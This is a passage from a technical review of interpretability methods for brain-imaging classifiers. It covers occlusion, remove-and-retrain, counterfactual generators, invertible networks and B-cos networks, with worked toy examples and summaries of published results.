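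Munroe and colleagues also describe the swap test, which adds patches instead of removing them. It pastes one patch from the patient's scan into a reference scan from another class, such as a healthy person's, and measures how the prediction changes. With a black image as the reference, adding the first pair raises the score by 4 and adding the second raises it by 2. Both pairs now receive credit, but the effects sum to 6, while the two pairs together raise the score by only 4. Each pair's Shapley value (3 for the first, 1 for the second) is halfway between the effects of removing and adding that pair.

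### Patch size and cost in three dimensions

In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) applied occlusion to a three-dimensional network. They trained it on scans of 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy people, and it classified 77% of scans correctly. They covered part of each scan with a patch of 40 × 40 × 40 voxels, and also tried covering one region of a brain atlas at a time.

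All the methods Rieke and colleagues compared highlighted the temporal lobe, but to different degrees. In maps for the patients, the gradient method gave 6% of the total importance to the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain. Covering the image with a cubic patch gave it 12%, and covering whole regions gave it 30%. They point out that no patch can fully cover evidence that is spread across the cortex. The rest stays visible, as in the four-voxel network, so the map shows little importance. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) also lists ignoring connections among regions as a limitation of occlusion.

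A cube 40 voxels wide contains 64,000 voxels, many times the volume of a hippocampus, so a large effect does not show which structure inside the cube mattered. Smaller cubes are more precise but require more runs of the network. In *ICAM*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020) used cubes 10 voxels wide, moved 5 voxels at a time, on scans of 128 × 160 × 128 voxels. Covering a whole scan this way takes about 19,000 runs, whereas their integrated gradients took 200 steps. Testing every pair of these cubes for redundancy would take about 188 million runs, or three weeks per scan at a hundred runs a second.

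### A scan with a hole in it

A scan with a missing cube looks unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because of the hole itself rather than the information it removed. Rieke and colleagues had rescaled every voxel to an average of zero across the training scans, so their patch had average intensities instead of being black. They still suspected that the network might respond to the patch as if it were atrophy, the loss of brain tissue, and raise the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease.

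Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. They used ResNet-50, which normally classifies 76.7% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like these. Replacing a single patch damages a scan much less, so the effect is probably smaller there.

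In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) also object that deleting the diseased part of a scan produces one with an "undetermined diagnosis" rather than a healthy scan. The map may show where the evidence was, but not whether a structure had shrunk or grown.

Occlusion correctly measures how the network's output changes when part of a scan is masked, but the clinician wants to know how the prediction would differ for a brain that could exist.

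### Prediction difference analysis

One remedy is to fill the hole with plausible values. Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, averages the prediction over the values that the missing part could have had:

P(c | x without w) = Σ P(w = v | rest of x) · P(c | x with w = v)

Here c is the class, w is the missing part, and the sum runs over its possible values v. The original method removed one feature at a time and, to simplify the calculation, drew its values without regard to the rest of the image. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, removed whole patches and drew their contents from a normal distribution that depends on the surrounding voxels. They took ten samples for each patch and compared the odds before and after:

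evidence = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where odds = P / (1 − P)

If the probability of disease falls from 0.8 to an average of 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the evidence is 2. A negative value means the patch counted against the class. The patches overlap, and each voxel's value is the average over the patches that contain it.

In the four-voxel network, suppose x1 is equally likely to be 2 or 3 given its surroundings. The score is then 1 or 3, with an average of 2, so removing x1 this way lowers the score by 1, whereas replacing it with zero lowered the score by 2.

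This method gives a patch a large value only if the patch affects the prediction and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A patch in the middle of an enlarged ventricle is surrounded by fluid, so the sampled values will look like fluid too. The patch will receive a value near zero, even if the network relies on the size of the ventricle. Zintgraf and colleagues expect better image models to reduce the weight of predictable pixels even further.

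In tests on convolutional networks for photographs, the method took 20 to 70 minutes per picture. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but its sign was hard to interpret. Removing patches 10 pixels wide gave clearer maps, while very large patches made the maps blurry.

Zintgraf and colleagues' brain experiment used diffusion MRI from 100 people with HIV and 70 healthy people. They converted the scans into maps of fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. The model was a logistic regression on 12 slices of each scan, not a convolutional network. It classified 69.3% of a balanced sample correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The attribution maps differed from person to person and were less scattered than a plot of the model's weights. The researchers present these maps as a demonstration and claim no medical validity.

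The log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the voxels, so the experiment did not test the method on interactions between voxels.

It took about half an hour per scan with patches 3 voxels wide. With the same settings, a brain-age network with an input of 160 × 192 × 160 voxels would need about 47 million runs per scan, which would take five and a half days at a hundred runs a second.

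### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues instead removed pixels from the training pictures too, so that the altered test pictures resembled the training data. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), compares attribution methods. For each method, they computed maps for all training and test pictures, replaced the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. If a method has found the important pixels, the accuracy of the new networks should fall sharply.

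The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages, but two variants did far better than a random choice. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR tests new networks rather than the one that the maps were supposed to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If a brain-age network relies on the left hippocampus, removing that region from every scan might hardly change accuracy, because a new network can learn to use the right hippocampus instead. A correct map would then score poorly on ROAR. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the procedure as indicating the key features in a dataset more than measuring one particular model.

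Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to illustrate the benefit of retraining. All 16 features contained shared noise, and 4 also contained a signal. When they removed the 12 features without a signal first, the original linear model soon lost accuracy, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative features were removed too. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. But the 12 features are suppressor variables. If the original model used them to cancel noise, its fall in accuracy correctly showed that it depended on them.

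ROAR is biased even as a test of what the data contain. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before removing the highest-ranked pixels. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because the highest-ranked pixels in a blurred map form connected areas, whose contents are harder to infer from the rest of the image. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

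Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can score better than a map with such information. Suppose a label always equals the first of two features, but some models rely on the second. Maps that always mark the first feature contain no information about the models, yet they score better than maps that correctly mark the feature each model relies on, because only removing the first feature destroys the information about the label.

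### Generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of the scan that leads the network to a different prediction. An image generator usually produces it, and subtracting the original scan from it gives the map. This map can show a direction of change, for instance that a smaller ventricle would lower the predicted age.

The same scan can have many counterfactuals. To lower the score of (3, 1, 2, 1) from 3 to 1, we can reduce x1 by 1, which gives (2, 1, 2, 1), or raise x2 by 1, which gives (3, 2, 2, 1). Any mixture of the two with the same total change also works, and no smaller total change is enough. Both images get the same score, so the choice between them depends on the generator. A target further from the original score can reveal more. To lower the score to −1, every counterfactual also has to change the second pair, which occluding one pair at a time had missed.

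*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explains an existing network for two-dimensional brain MRI slices. The network must assign the counterfactual image to another class, and the image should be as similar as possible to the original. Changes too small to see can meet both criteria, because they can make a classifier predict the wrong class. A useful counterfactual also has to look like a real scan.

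For this purpose, *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. The method uses the existing classifier's gradient to find how to change the code, then decodes the changed code. Training an autoencoder for whole volumes would take more data and memory than is usually available, so the method encodes and decodes the scan slice by slice.

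### Counterfactuals for Alzheimer's disease

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. One generates images, and the other, called the critic or discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Baumgartner and colleagues used this design in VA-GAN. Their generator adds a map to the scan of a person with Alzheimer's disease, so that the critic cannot distinguish the result from scans of people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a slighter decline that sometimes precedes the disease. The objective is

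E[D(x0)] − E[D(x1 + M(x1))] + λ · ‖M(x1)‖

Here x0 is a scan from the MCI group, x1 is a scan from the Alzheimer's group, M is the generated map, D is the critic's output and E is the average over scans. The critic is trained to maximise this quantity and the generator to minimise it. The last term keeps the map small.

Baumgartner and colleagues used 5,778 scans of 1,288 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that scans people repeatedly over several years. Fifty people in the test set progressed from MCI to Alzheimer's disease during the study. The difference between their earlier and later scans gave a map of the observed change, although it also reflected normal ageing and measurement noise. They compared maps using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 if two maps differ only in scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

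Two later studies used the same measure and the same source of scans. Bass and colleagues tested ICAM, a model that makes both the prediction and the map, on 61 people who had progressed. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (Oh, Yoon and Suk, 2021) explains a separate classifier, already trained to distinguish people who were healthy, had MCI or had Alzheimer's disease. Oh, Yoon and Suk kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained a generator to add a map that moved the scan into a chosen class. The training objective also required the image to be realistic, the map to be small and smooth, and the original scan to be recoverable. They evaluated the maps on 12 people.

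The table shows the average correlation with the observed change when each method changed an Alzheimer's scan towards MCI. Integrated gradients does not change a scan towards a diagnosis, and it explains a different classifier in each study.

| Study | Integrated gradients | VA-GAN | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.27 | VA-GAN |
| Bass and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
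| Oh and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The generators had the highest correlation in every study, but the figures for a single method vary so much between studies that only comparisons within a study are meaningful. Bass and colleagues attribute their different result for VA-GAN to stricter selection of scans, a smaller training set and small differences in processing. They also compared absolute values, which ignores whether a region became brighter or darker.

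### Diffusion models

Recent work on three-dimensional brain MRI often uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling* (2026) compares two of them, AG-LDM and BrLP, by simulating how the brains of 200 healthy people would have changed if they had developed Alzheimer's disease. AG-LDM shrank the hippocampus by 7.3% on average, while BrLP enlarged it by 8.1%, although the disease shrinks it. AG-LDM also shrank the hippocampus by 5.2% when it simulated normal ageing, so less than a third of the 7.3% was specific to the disease.

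*Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) simulated alcohol use disorder by modifying a mask of the brain's anatomy, then generating a scan from the mask and the real MRI. The volumes of cortical regions in the generated scans did not differ significantly from those of real people in the same group. Diffusion models that received only the disease label did not reproduce the structural changes. Group-level agreement is weaker evidence than the overlap measured in the GAN studies, because a generator can match a group's average and still be wrong about each person in it.

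### Does the difference explain the classifier?

Both diffusion studies give the generator a diagnosis to simulate, and VA-GAN learns from two groups of patients. VA-GAN's objective does not include the output of a diagnostic network, so if a hospital replaced its diagnostic network, VA-GAN would still produce the same map for the same patient. Such a map describes how the generator represents the disease. The opposite results for the hippocampus show how much the map can depend on the generator.

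Baumgartner and colleagues say their method does not rely on a classifier. They wanted to find every visible effect of a disease, and a classifier may not use some effects if others are enough for the diagnosis. *ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument for generative models. The argument is good if the goal is to study the disease, but an accurate explanation of the classifier should leave out any effects it does not use.

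Baumgartner and colleagues tested VA-GAN and integrated gradients on artificial images. Every "patient" image contained a square in the centre and a second square in one of two corners. VA-GAN found both squares, and its maps had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effect. Integrated gradients, applied to a trained classifier, mostly highlighted the central square, and its maps had a correlation of only 0.36. But the central square was enough to recognise a patient. If the classifier used only that square, integrated gradients explained the classifier better, despite the lower correlation with the true effect.

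Oh and colleagues include the classifier they want to explain, and they criticise VA-GAN and ICAM for not explaining a classifier's decision. However, their correlations measure how closely the maps resemble real disease, not how faithfully they reflect the classifier, which assigned only 58% of scans to the correct one of three classes. Across all the changes they tested, their maps had correlations of 0.29 to 0.37, only 0.01 to 0.10 higher than those of VA-GAN, which had no access to the classifier. Most of this agreement was therefore possible without any information about the classifier.

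If the classifier assigns the altered scan to the new class, the changes together are enough to change its decision, but some of them may be unnecessary. Suppose a generator has learned that x1 and x3 usually shrink together, as the left and right hippocampus do. To lower the score of (3, 1, 2, 1) to 1, it produces (2, 1, 1, 1). The map shows equal changes in x1 and x3, but the change in x3 was unnecessary because (2, 1, 2, 1) also has a score of 1.

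A researcher can detect this by undoing the changes one region at a time and rerunning the network. Restoring x3 leaves the score at 1, while restoring x1 brings it back to 3. This is a form of occlusion with realistic replacements, so redundancy can still hide contributions. The randomisation test for backward methods also works here and would show which parts of the map come from the generator or the scan.

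Researchers can also use generators to answer a narrower question, such as whether the predicted age of 71 would fall if the patient's ventricles were smaller. In *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether six generators, three based on autoencoders and three on GANs, could change the volume of one brain region without changing the rest. They trained the generators on ADNI scans and used separate software to measure the volumes in the generated images.

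A basic autoencoder came closest to the requested volumes, but its images were blurred. A hierarchical version, which represents the scan at several resolutions, was less accurate for the ventricles. Its average error in ventricle volume was 0.082 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.028 for the basic one. But when no change was requested, it returned almost identical scans even after ten passes. All six generators also altered regions that should have stayed the same. In one example, reducing the parietal lobe enlarged the frontal lobe.

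A researcher would therefore need to pass the 62-year-old's scan through the generator without editing it and check that the network still predicts 71. If the prediction then falls when the generator shrinks the ventricles, the researcher also has to measure the other regions, because an unintended change in one of them could have caused the fall.

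## Models built so that they can be inverted

Counterfactual maps usually depend in part on a separate image generator. Some researchers instead build the classifier from layers with exact inverses. They can then change the values at a late layer and calculate which image would have produced the new values.

Researchers call these networks invertible, but only the layers before the score have an inverse.

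### Reversible blocks

A reversible block splits its input into two parts of equal size, x1 and x2, usually by putting half of the channels in each. It then computes

y2 = x2 + F(x1)

y1 = x1 + G(y2)

To undo the block, we subtract what it added, in the opposite order:

x1 = y1 − G(y2)

x2 = y2 − F(x1)

F and G can be small stacks of convolutions and ReLUs. They do not need inverses, because we only run them forwards. For example, let F(x1) = ReLU(x1) and G(y2) = 2 · ReLU(y2). The input (3, 1) gives y2 = 1 + 3 = 4 and y1 = 3 + 8 = 11. We recover the input by computing x1 = 11 − G(4) = 11 − 8 = 3 and then x2 = 4 − F(3) = 4 − 3 = 1. The earlier two-voxel network, which computed b = x2 + ReLU(a) and kept a, contains half of such a block.

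A network must also shrink the grid, which max pooling does by discarding values. Zhuang and colleagues use a wavelet transform instead. The simplest one, the Haar wavelet, replaces two neighbouring values with their mean and their difference. The pair (3, 1) becomes a mean of 2 and a difference of 2. Adding half the difference to the mean gives back 3, and subtracting it gives back 1. In a two-dimensional image, the transform turns each channel into four channels of half the height and width. In a three-dimensional scan it would produce eight, so a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels would become eight grids of 64 × 64 × 64, with the same total of 2,097,152 values.

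Every layer of an invertible network has at least as many values as the image, but the computer does not have to store them all during training, because it can recalculate each layer's values from those of the next. Schirrmeister and Ball (2019), in *Deep Invertible Networks for EEG-based brain-signal decoding*, point out that memory use therefore does not grow with the number of layers, which makes the design attractive for large medical data.

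*m-RevNet* (2021) compares reversible blocks with another design, i-ResNet. i-ResNet keeps the more common form y = x + g(x) but limits the weights so that the output of g always changes by less than its input does. There is no formula for the inverse, but repeatedly computing y − g(x) from the latest estimate of x converges on the input. If g(x) = 0.5 · x and y = 3, starting from x = 3 gives 1.5, 2.25, then 1.875, approaching 2.

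### i-RevNet

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed with *i-RevNet* that a network can classify images well without discarding irrelevant detail layer by layer, which many researchers had believed was necessary. They started from RevNet, which has reversible blocks but also max pooling and other steps without an inverse, and replaced those steps with one that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels.

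They trained two versions on ImageNet. One adds channels of zeros to the image, so its layers have more values than the original image. The other has the same number of values as the image at every layer.

| Network | Invertible up to the last block | Parameters | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, with added channels | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
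| i-RevNet, same size as the image | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The invertible networks thus either lost about two percentage points of accuracy or needed many more parameters, but their inputs could be recovered almost perfectly. When Jacobsen and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the last block of the smaller version, the average error was 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the image's length as a vector, close to the computer's rounding error. Zhuang and colleagues found a distance on the order of 10⁻⁶ between original and reconstruction for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

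i-RevNet loses information after its last block, where it averages each channel over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the class scores with a linear layer. In the smaller version, averaging reduces 150,528 values to 3,072, and the linear layer reduces these to 1,000. A brain-age network would output a single value.

Most of the information the network preserves is unnecessary for its task. Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the averaged features for 100 of the classes, keeping only the directions in which the features varied most. Accuracy dropped significantly only when they kept 200 directions or fewer.

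An invertible network does let us list images that share a score. In the two-voxel network, b is the larger voxel value. If b is the score and equals 3, we can choose any a and invert the network to get an image with that score. For example, a = 1 gives the image (3, 2), a = 2 gives (3, 1) and a = −1 gives (2, 3). With an ordinary network, we have to search for such images.

### From the decision boundary back to an image

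Zhuang and colleagues use the inverse to explain a classifier's decision. They treat the network as an invertible function T, which turns the image x into features z, followed by a linear classifier with weights w and bias b. In feature space, the decision boundary is a flat surface on which w · z + b = 0. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the features z = T(x).
2. Find the nearest point on the boundary, zp = z − [(w · z + b) / ‖w‖²] · w.
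3. Invert this point to get an image, xp = T⁻¹(zp).
4. Take the difference x − xp as the explanation.

With more than two classes, they use the boundary between the two most probable ones. To rank the pixels, they multiply the difference by the gradient and ignore the sign:

importance = |∇f · (x − xp)|, pixel by pixel

The boundary image is a baseline that comes from the network itself. On handwritten digits, which the network classified with over 99% accuracy, these images were easy to understand. Moving an 8 towards the boundary with 3 removed its left half, and moving a 7 towards the boundary with 2 added a line at the bottom.

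The same formula works for any target score, so we can also use it with a brain-age network, which has no decision boundary. For the 62-year-old patient with a predicted age of 71, we could move the features to the nearest point with a score of 62 and invert that point.

### What is exact and what is not

The image xp really does have the features zp. However, "nearest" refers to distances between features, and training for accuracy does not fix these. Suppose that a two-voxel classifier detects a disease when the larger voxel exceeds 2. Its score is b − 2, which is 1 for the image (3, 2). The other feature, a, has no effect on the score, so we can replace it with a mixture of a and b. The network stays invertible and gives every image the same score as before, but the explanation changes:

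| Feature stored beside b | Boundary image | Difference | Importance, gradient at the image | Importance, gradient at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a + b | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a − 2b | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The method therefore lacks implementation invariance. None of these boundary images is the nearest one in terms of voxels, which is (2, 2).

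The last row also shows the weakness of the importance score, which relies on a first-order approximation that treats the network as linear between the image and the boundary. Zhuang and colleagues take the gradient at the boundary in their work on images and at the input in their autism study. In that row, one choice gives a total of 2 and the other gives 0, although the score is 1.

If the network is linear, the approximation is exact, but the difference x − xp is always a multiple of the weights, so patients' maps differ only in strength. The method also assigns importance to suppressors. For the model x1 − x2 and the image (6, 5), the boundary image is (5.5, 5.5) and both inputs have an importance of 0.5, although x2 contains only noise.

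In a convolutional version with average pooling, the classifier gives every position in a channel the same weight. Step 2 therefore shifts all positions in a channel by the same amount. Any spatial detail in the difference comes from how the inverse responds to this uniform shift.

The tiny reconstruction errors were measured on unaltered features, so they do not guarantee a sensible image when the features are changed. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to an image in different directions affect the features of i-RevNet. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of the 150,528 directions accounted for 80% of the total squared effect, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. The inverse stretches the directions that the network compresses, so a small shift in the features along one of them can change the image a great deal. When they blended the features of two photographs and inverted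 the result, the images in between were mostly recognisable but noisy. A boundary scan could likewise contain changes that no brain would undergo.

### Brain connections in autism

Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD*, applied the method to functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen over time. Their data came from 530 people with autism and 505 without. They divided each brain into 200 regions, averaged the signal within each, and computed the correlation between every pair. The network took these 200 · 199 / 2 = 19,900 correlations per person as input, rather than voxels. It had two reversible blocks with fully connected layers instead of convolutions.

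It classified 71% of people correctly in cross-validation, compared with 70% for an earlier deep network and 68% for an ordinary two-layer network. The raw values of the three most important connections barely separated the two groups, while the differences x − xp separated them clearly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model each entry of the difference is the score times a constant, so every entry separates the groups exactly as well as the classifier does.

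To test the ranking on a new task, Zhuang and colleagues predicted scores on a questionnaire about social behaviour from either all the connections or only the top 10%. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured scores:

| Score | All connections | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Awareness | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Cognition | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Communication | 0.20 | 0.28 |
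| Motivation | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Mannerisms | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The selected connections did better on every score. But Zhuang and colleagues chose them by averaging importance over the entire dataset, apparently including the people on whom they later tested the predictions. Since these scores are related to the diagnosis, this could have inflated the results. Their selection also did better than one made by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. But each selection was used in a different type of regression model, so the comparison does not show whether the ranking itself was better.

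### Typical signals for healthy and abnormal EEG

An invertible network can also show what it has learned about a whole class. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Schirrmeister and Ball trained invertible networks to model the probability of an EEG signal for each class:

p(x | class) = p(T(x) | class) · |det J|

On the right, the features follow a normal distribution with a different mean for each class. The determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of T, measures how much T stretches or squeezes space around x. Reversible blocks like those described above leave volumes unchanged, so this factor is 1 for them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class from the signal.

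Their first network distinguished hand movements from rest with 82.9% accuracy, about ten percentage points below two ordinary convolutional networks. *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG* (2025) describes a better version, which classifies recordings as normal or pathological. It takes two seconds of signal from 21 electrodes and shortens the signal with Haar wavelets. Adding a classification term to the training objective helped make it competitive. Its accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 83.4% to 86.2% for four ordinary networks reported in *Understanding Pathology Decoding With Invertible Networks*, a thesis chapter on the same work.

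The researchers inverted the mean of each class's feature distribution to obtain a prototype for that class. The prototypes showed known signs, such as a stronger alpha rhythm at the back of the head in healthy people. They also differed unexpectedly at the front of the head, in frequencies below 0.5 Hz. The researchers then removed everything above 0.5 Hz from the recordings and trained a new network, which still reached 75.4%. A direct analysis of the recordings confirmed that healthy people had stronger activity at these frequencies at the front of the head, possibly because the patients moved their eyes less.

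The researchers used the inverse well, treating the prototype as a source of hypotheses and testing them on the data. They warn against interpreting the prototype's features one at a time. An oscillation at one electrode may not predict the class by itself, because the network's output depends on the whole signal.

As an alternative, they searched for a signal at a single electrode that would make one class probable regardless of what the other electrodes recorded. They found no such signal for some electrodes. In those cases, the network may rely on relations between electrodes, which would also be hard to show in a map of separate contributions.

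### Modelling the scan instead of the age

Mauri and colleagues use "inverting" in another sense. Their generative model, introduced earlier, describes how age or disease changes the scan:

t = m + x · wG + noise

Inverting it means going from the scan t to the variable x with Bayes' rule. The scan has a probability for every possible age, and if all ages are equally likely beforehand, the prediction is the age under which the scan is most probable. With normally distributed noise, this is

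x̂ = v · wD · (t − m), where v = 1 / (wG · wD)

Here wD are the discriminative weights and v is the variance of the estimate. For a diagnosis, the same reasoning gives the probability of disease as 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of the voxels plus a constant.

In the earlier example with two voxels, the generative map was (1, 0), the noise had a correlation of 0.9, and v was 0.19. Suppose a scan differs from the average by (10, 2). The predicted x is 10 − 0.9 · 2 = 8.2, and the model splits the scan into

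(10, 2) = 8.2 · (1, 0) + (1.8, 2)

Age does not affect the second voxel, so its deviation of 2 must be noise. Given the correlation, the expected noise in the first voxel is 1.8, so the model attributes the remaining 8.2 to age. This division is unique if we accept the model, but it divides the scan rather than the score. It shows which part of this brain's appearance the model attributes to age.

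The matrix C, which describes the noise, is too large to estimate directly. For 100,000 voxels it would contain about 5 billion separate values. Mauri and colleagues therefore assume that the correlations come from a limited number of patterns:

noise = V · z + ε

C = V · Vᵀ + Δ

Each column of V is a pattern across the brain, and z contains the random amount of each pattern in one person. The rest, ε, is independent from voxel to voxel, and the diagonal matrix Δ contains its variances. Training fits m and wG by ordinary regression at each voxel. It then estimates V and Δ by alternately estimating how much of each pattern is present in every scan and updating the patterns to match. The user chooses only the number of patterns.

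### Accuracy against a convolutional network

Mauri and colleagues trained their generative model and a convolutional network on scans of people aged 44 to 82 from the UK Biobank and tested both on 1,000 others. The generative model was generally more accurate at predicting age with up to 2,600 training scans, but the convolutional network was more accurate with 5,200 and 7,800. The generative model was clearly better at predicting sex.

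| Training scans | Noise patterns | Training time, generative model | Training time, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1.2 minutes | 8 hours |
| 500 | 86 | 9.5 minutes | 18 hours |
| 1,000 | 120 | 32 minutes | 34 hours |
| 2,600 | 367 | 3 hours | 76 hours |
| 5,200 | 1,833 | 15 hours | 69 hours |
| 7,800 | 3,333 | 69 hours | 102 hours |

The times are not directly comparable because the generative model ran on an ordinary processor with 3 mm scans, while the network ran on a graphics processor with 1 mm scans.

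When Mauri and colleagues trained each method on several random samples of people, the generative model's predictions varied less from sample to sample but had a larger systematic error. This plausibly explains the change in ranking, because systematic error matters more once there is enough data to keep a flexible network stable.

Their version of the convolutional network was also less accurate than its original developers had reported, particularly for sex and for age with very large training sets. A better-tuned network might therefore outperform the generative model with less training data. Still, datasets on a specific disease rarely contain more than 1,000 to 3,000 people, so many clinical studies fall within the range where the generative model did well.

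### Counterfactual scans and their limits

The generative model can also show how a person's scan might look at another age. It keeps the person's noise and changes only x:

new scan = t + (new age − real age) · wG

Mauri and colleagues used this to make a 47-year-old's scan look 80 and an 80-year-old's scan look 47. The prediction changes by exactly the intended number of years. If this model had predicted 71 for our patient, subtracting 9 · wG from the scan would bring the prediction to 62. The same model produces both the prediction and the altered image, without a separate generator.

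But the formula adds the same map, multiplied by the number of years, to everyone's scan. A patient with an unusually large left ventricle and one with an unusually thin cortex would have identical difference images if the formula made both scans nine years younger. The difference image shows what nine years of ageing look like on average, so it cannot show why a particular patient looks old.

The counterfactual picture also includes changes to voxels that do not affect the prediction. With the earlier generative map (1, 0.9) and discriminative weights (1, 0), both voxels change, but the prediction depends only on the first.

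Linearity is part of the problem, and Mauri and colleagues can relax it by adding a term for the square of age. This reduced the average error from 4.73 to 4.36 years on 562 people aged 20 to 86. The effect of a year then depends on a person's age, but still not on the rest of their anatomy.

The causal interpretation requires further assumptions. The analysis must include every variable that affects both the scan and the condition, as age does in the Alzheimer's example. The condition must also cause the changes in the brain. If the symptom being predicted results from brain damage, causation runs the other way, and a region that stands out in the generative map need not have caused the symptom.

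Preparing the scans can also hide part of the effect. Mauri and colleagues warped each brain to match a template, which removed a significant part of the shrinkage due to age before the data reached the model. They suggest using the warps as additional inputs.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, to the distribution of real data. It could replace the linear parts of a generative brain model and make the model more flexible. Mauri and colleagues describe one such model for brain scans, published by Wilms and colleagues in 2022. It can simulate ageing and predict a person's age, but it requires more computation and an approximation of the scans.

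A more flexible model can predict less accurately. Mauri and colleagues compared their linear model with a variational autoencoder, which also turns a few hidden variables into a brain scan but does so with a neural network. The linear model was more accurate at every training size from 100 to 400 scans. The autoencoder has no exact inverse and needs approximations to make a prediction, which probably explains its larger systematic error.

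Flows can also explain classifiers that are not invertible. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow, again as a separate generator, on the degree of agreement within a group of classifiers. The user can then request counterfactuals that most of the group would assign to the target class, so these counterfactuals depend less on one training run.

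### Networks with a built-in division of the score

Other models make the score easier to divide instead of trying to recover the image. *GL-ICNN* (2025) combines a convolutional network for brain scans with an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs and sometimes of pairs of inputs. The convolutional network supplies the features, and training alternates between the two parts. The boosting machine shows how much each feature adds to the score, but tracing a feature back to voxels through the convolutional network is still a problem. The AUROC was 0.956 for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but only 0.694 for predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop the disease.

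B-cos networks divide the score among the pixels. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace each weighted sum in a network with

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0), the input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The input (3, 0) points in the same direction as the weights, so its cosine is 1 and the output is 3.

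For any given image, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, so the whole network reduces to one set of weights, W(x). Because the networks have no biases, the score is exactly the sum of the pixel values multiplied by these weights. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but the resulting weights do not generally resemble the input. Böhle and colleagues report over 80% accuracy on ImageNet for their best models, similar to conventional networks.

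An exact sum still does not show what each pixel contributed, because the weights W(x) themselves depend on the image. For the input (3, 4), the terms are 1.8 and 0. Although the second term is 0, setting the second input value to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3.

The design also discourages suppressors. In the example x1 − x2 with the image (6, 5), the weights are almost perpendicular to the image (cosine 0.09), so a unit with B = 2 would keep only 9% of its linear output. Discouraging suppressors makes the weights easier to read, but it could reduce accuracy in tasks that require cancelling noise, as brain-age prediction may.

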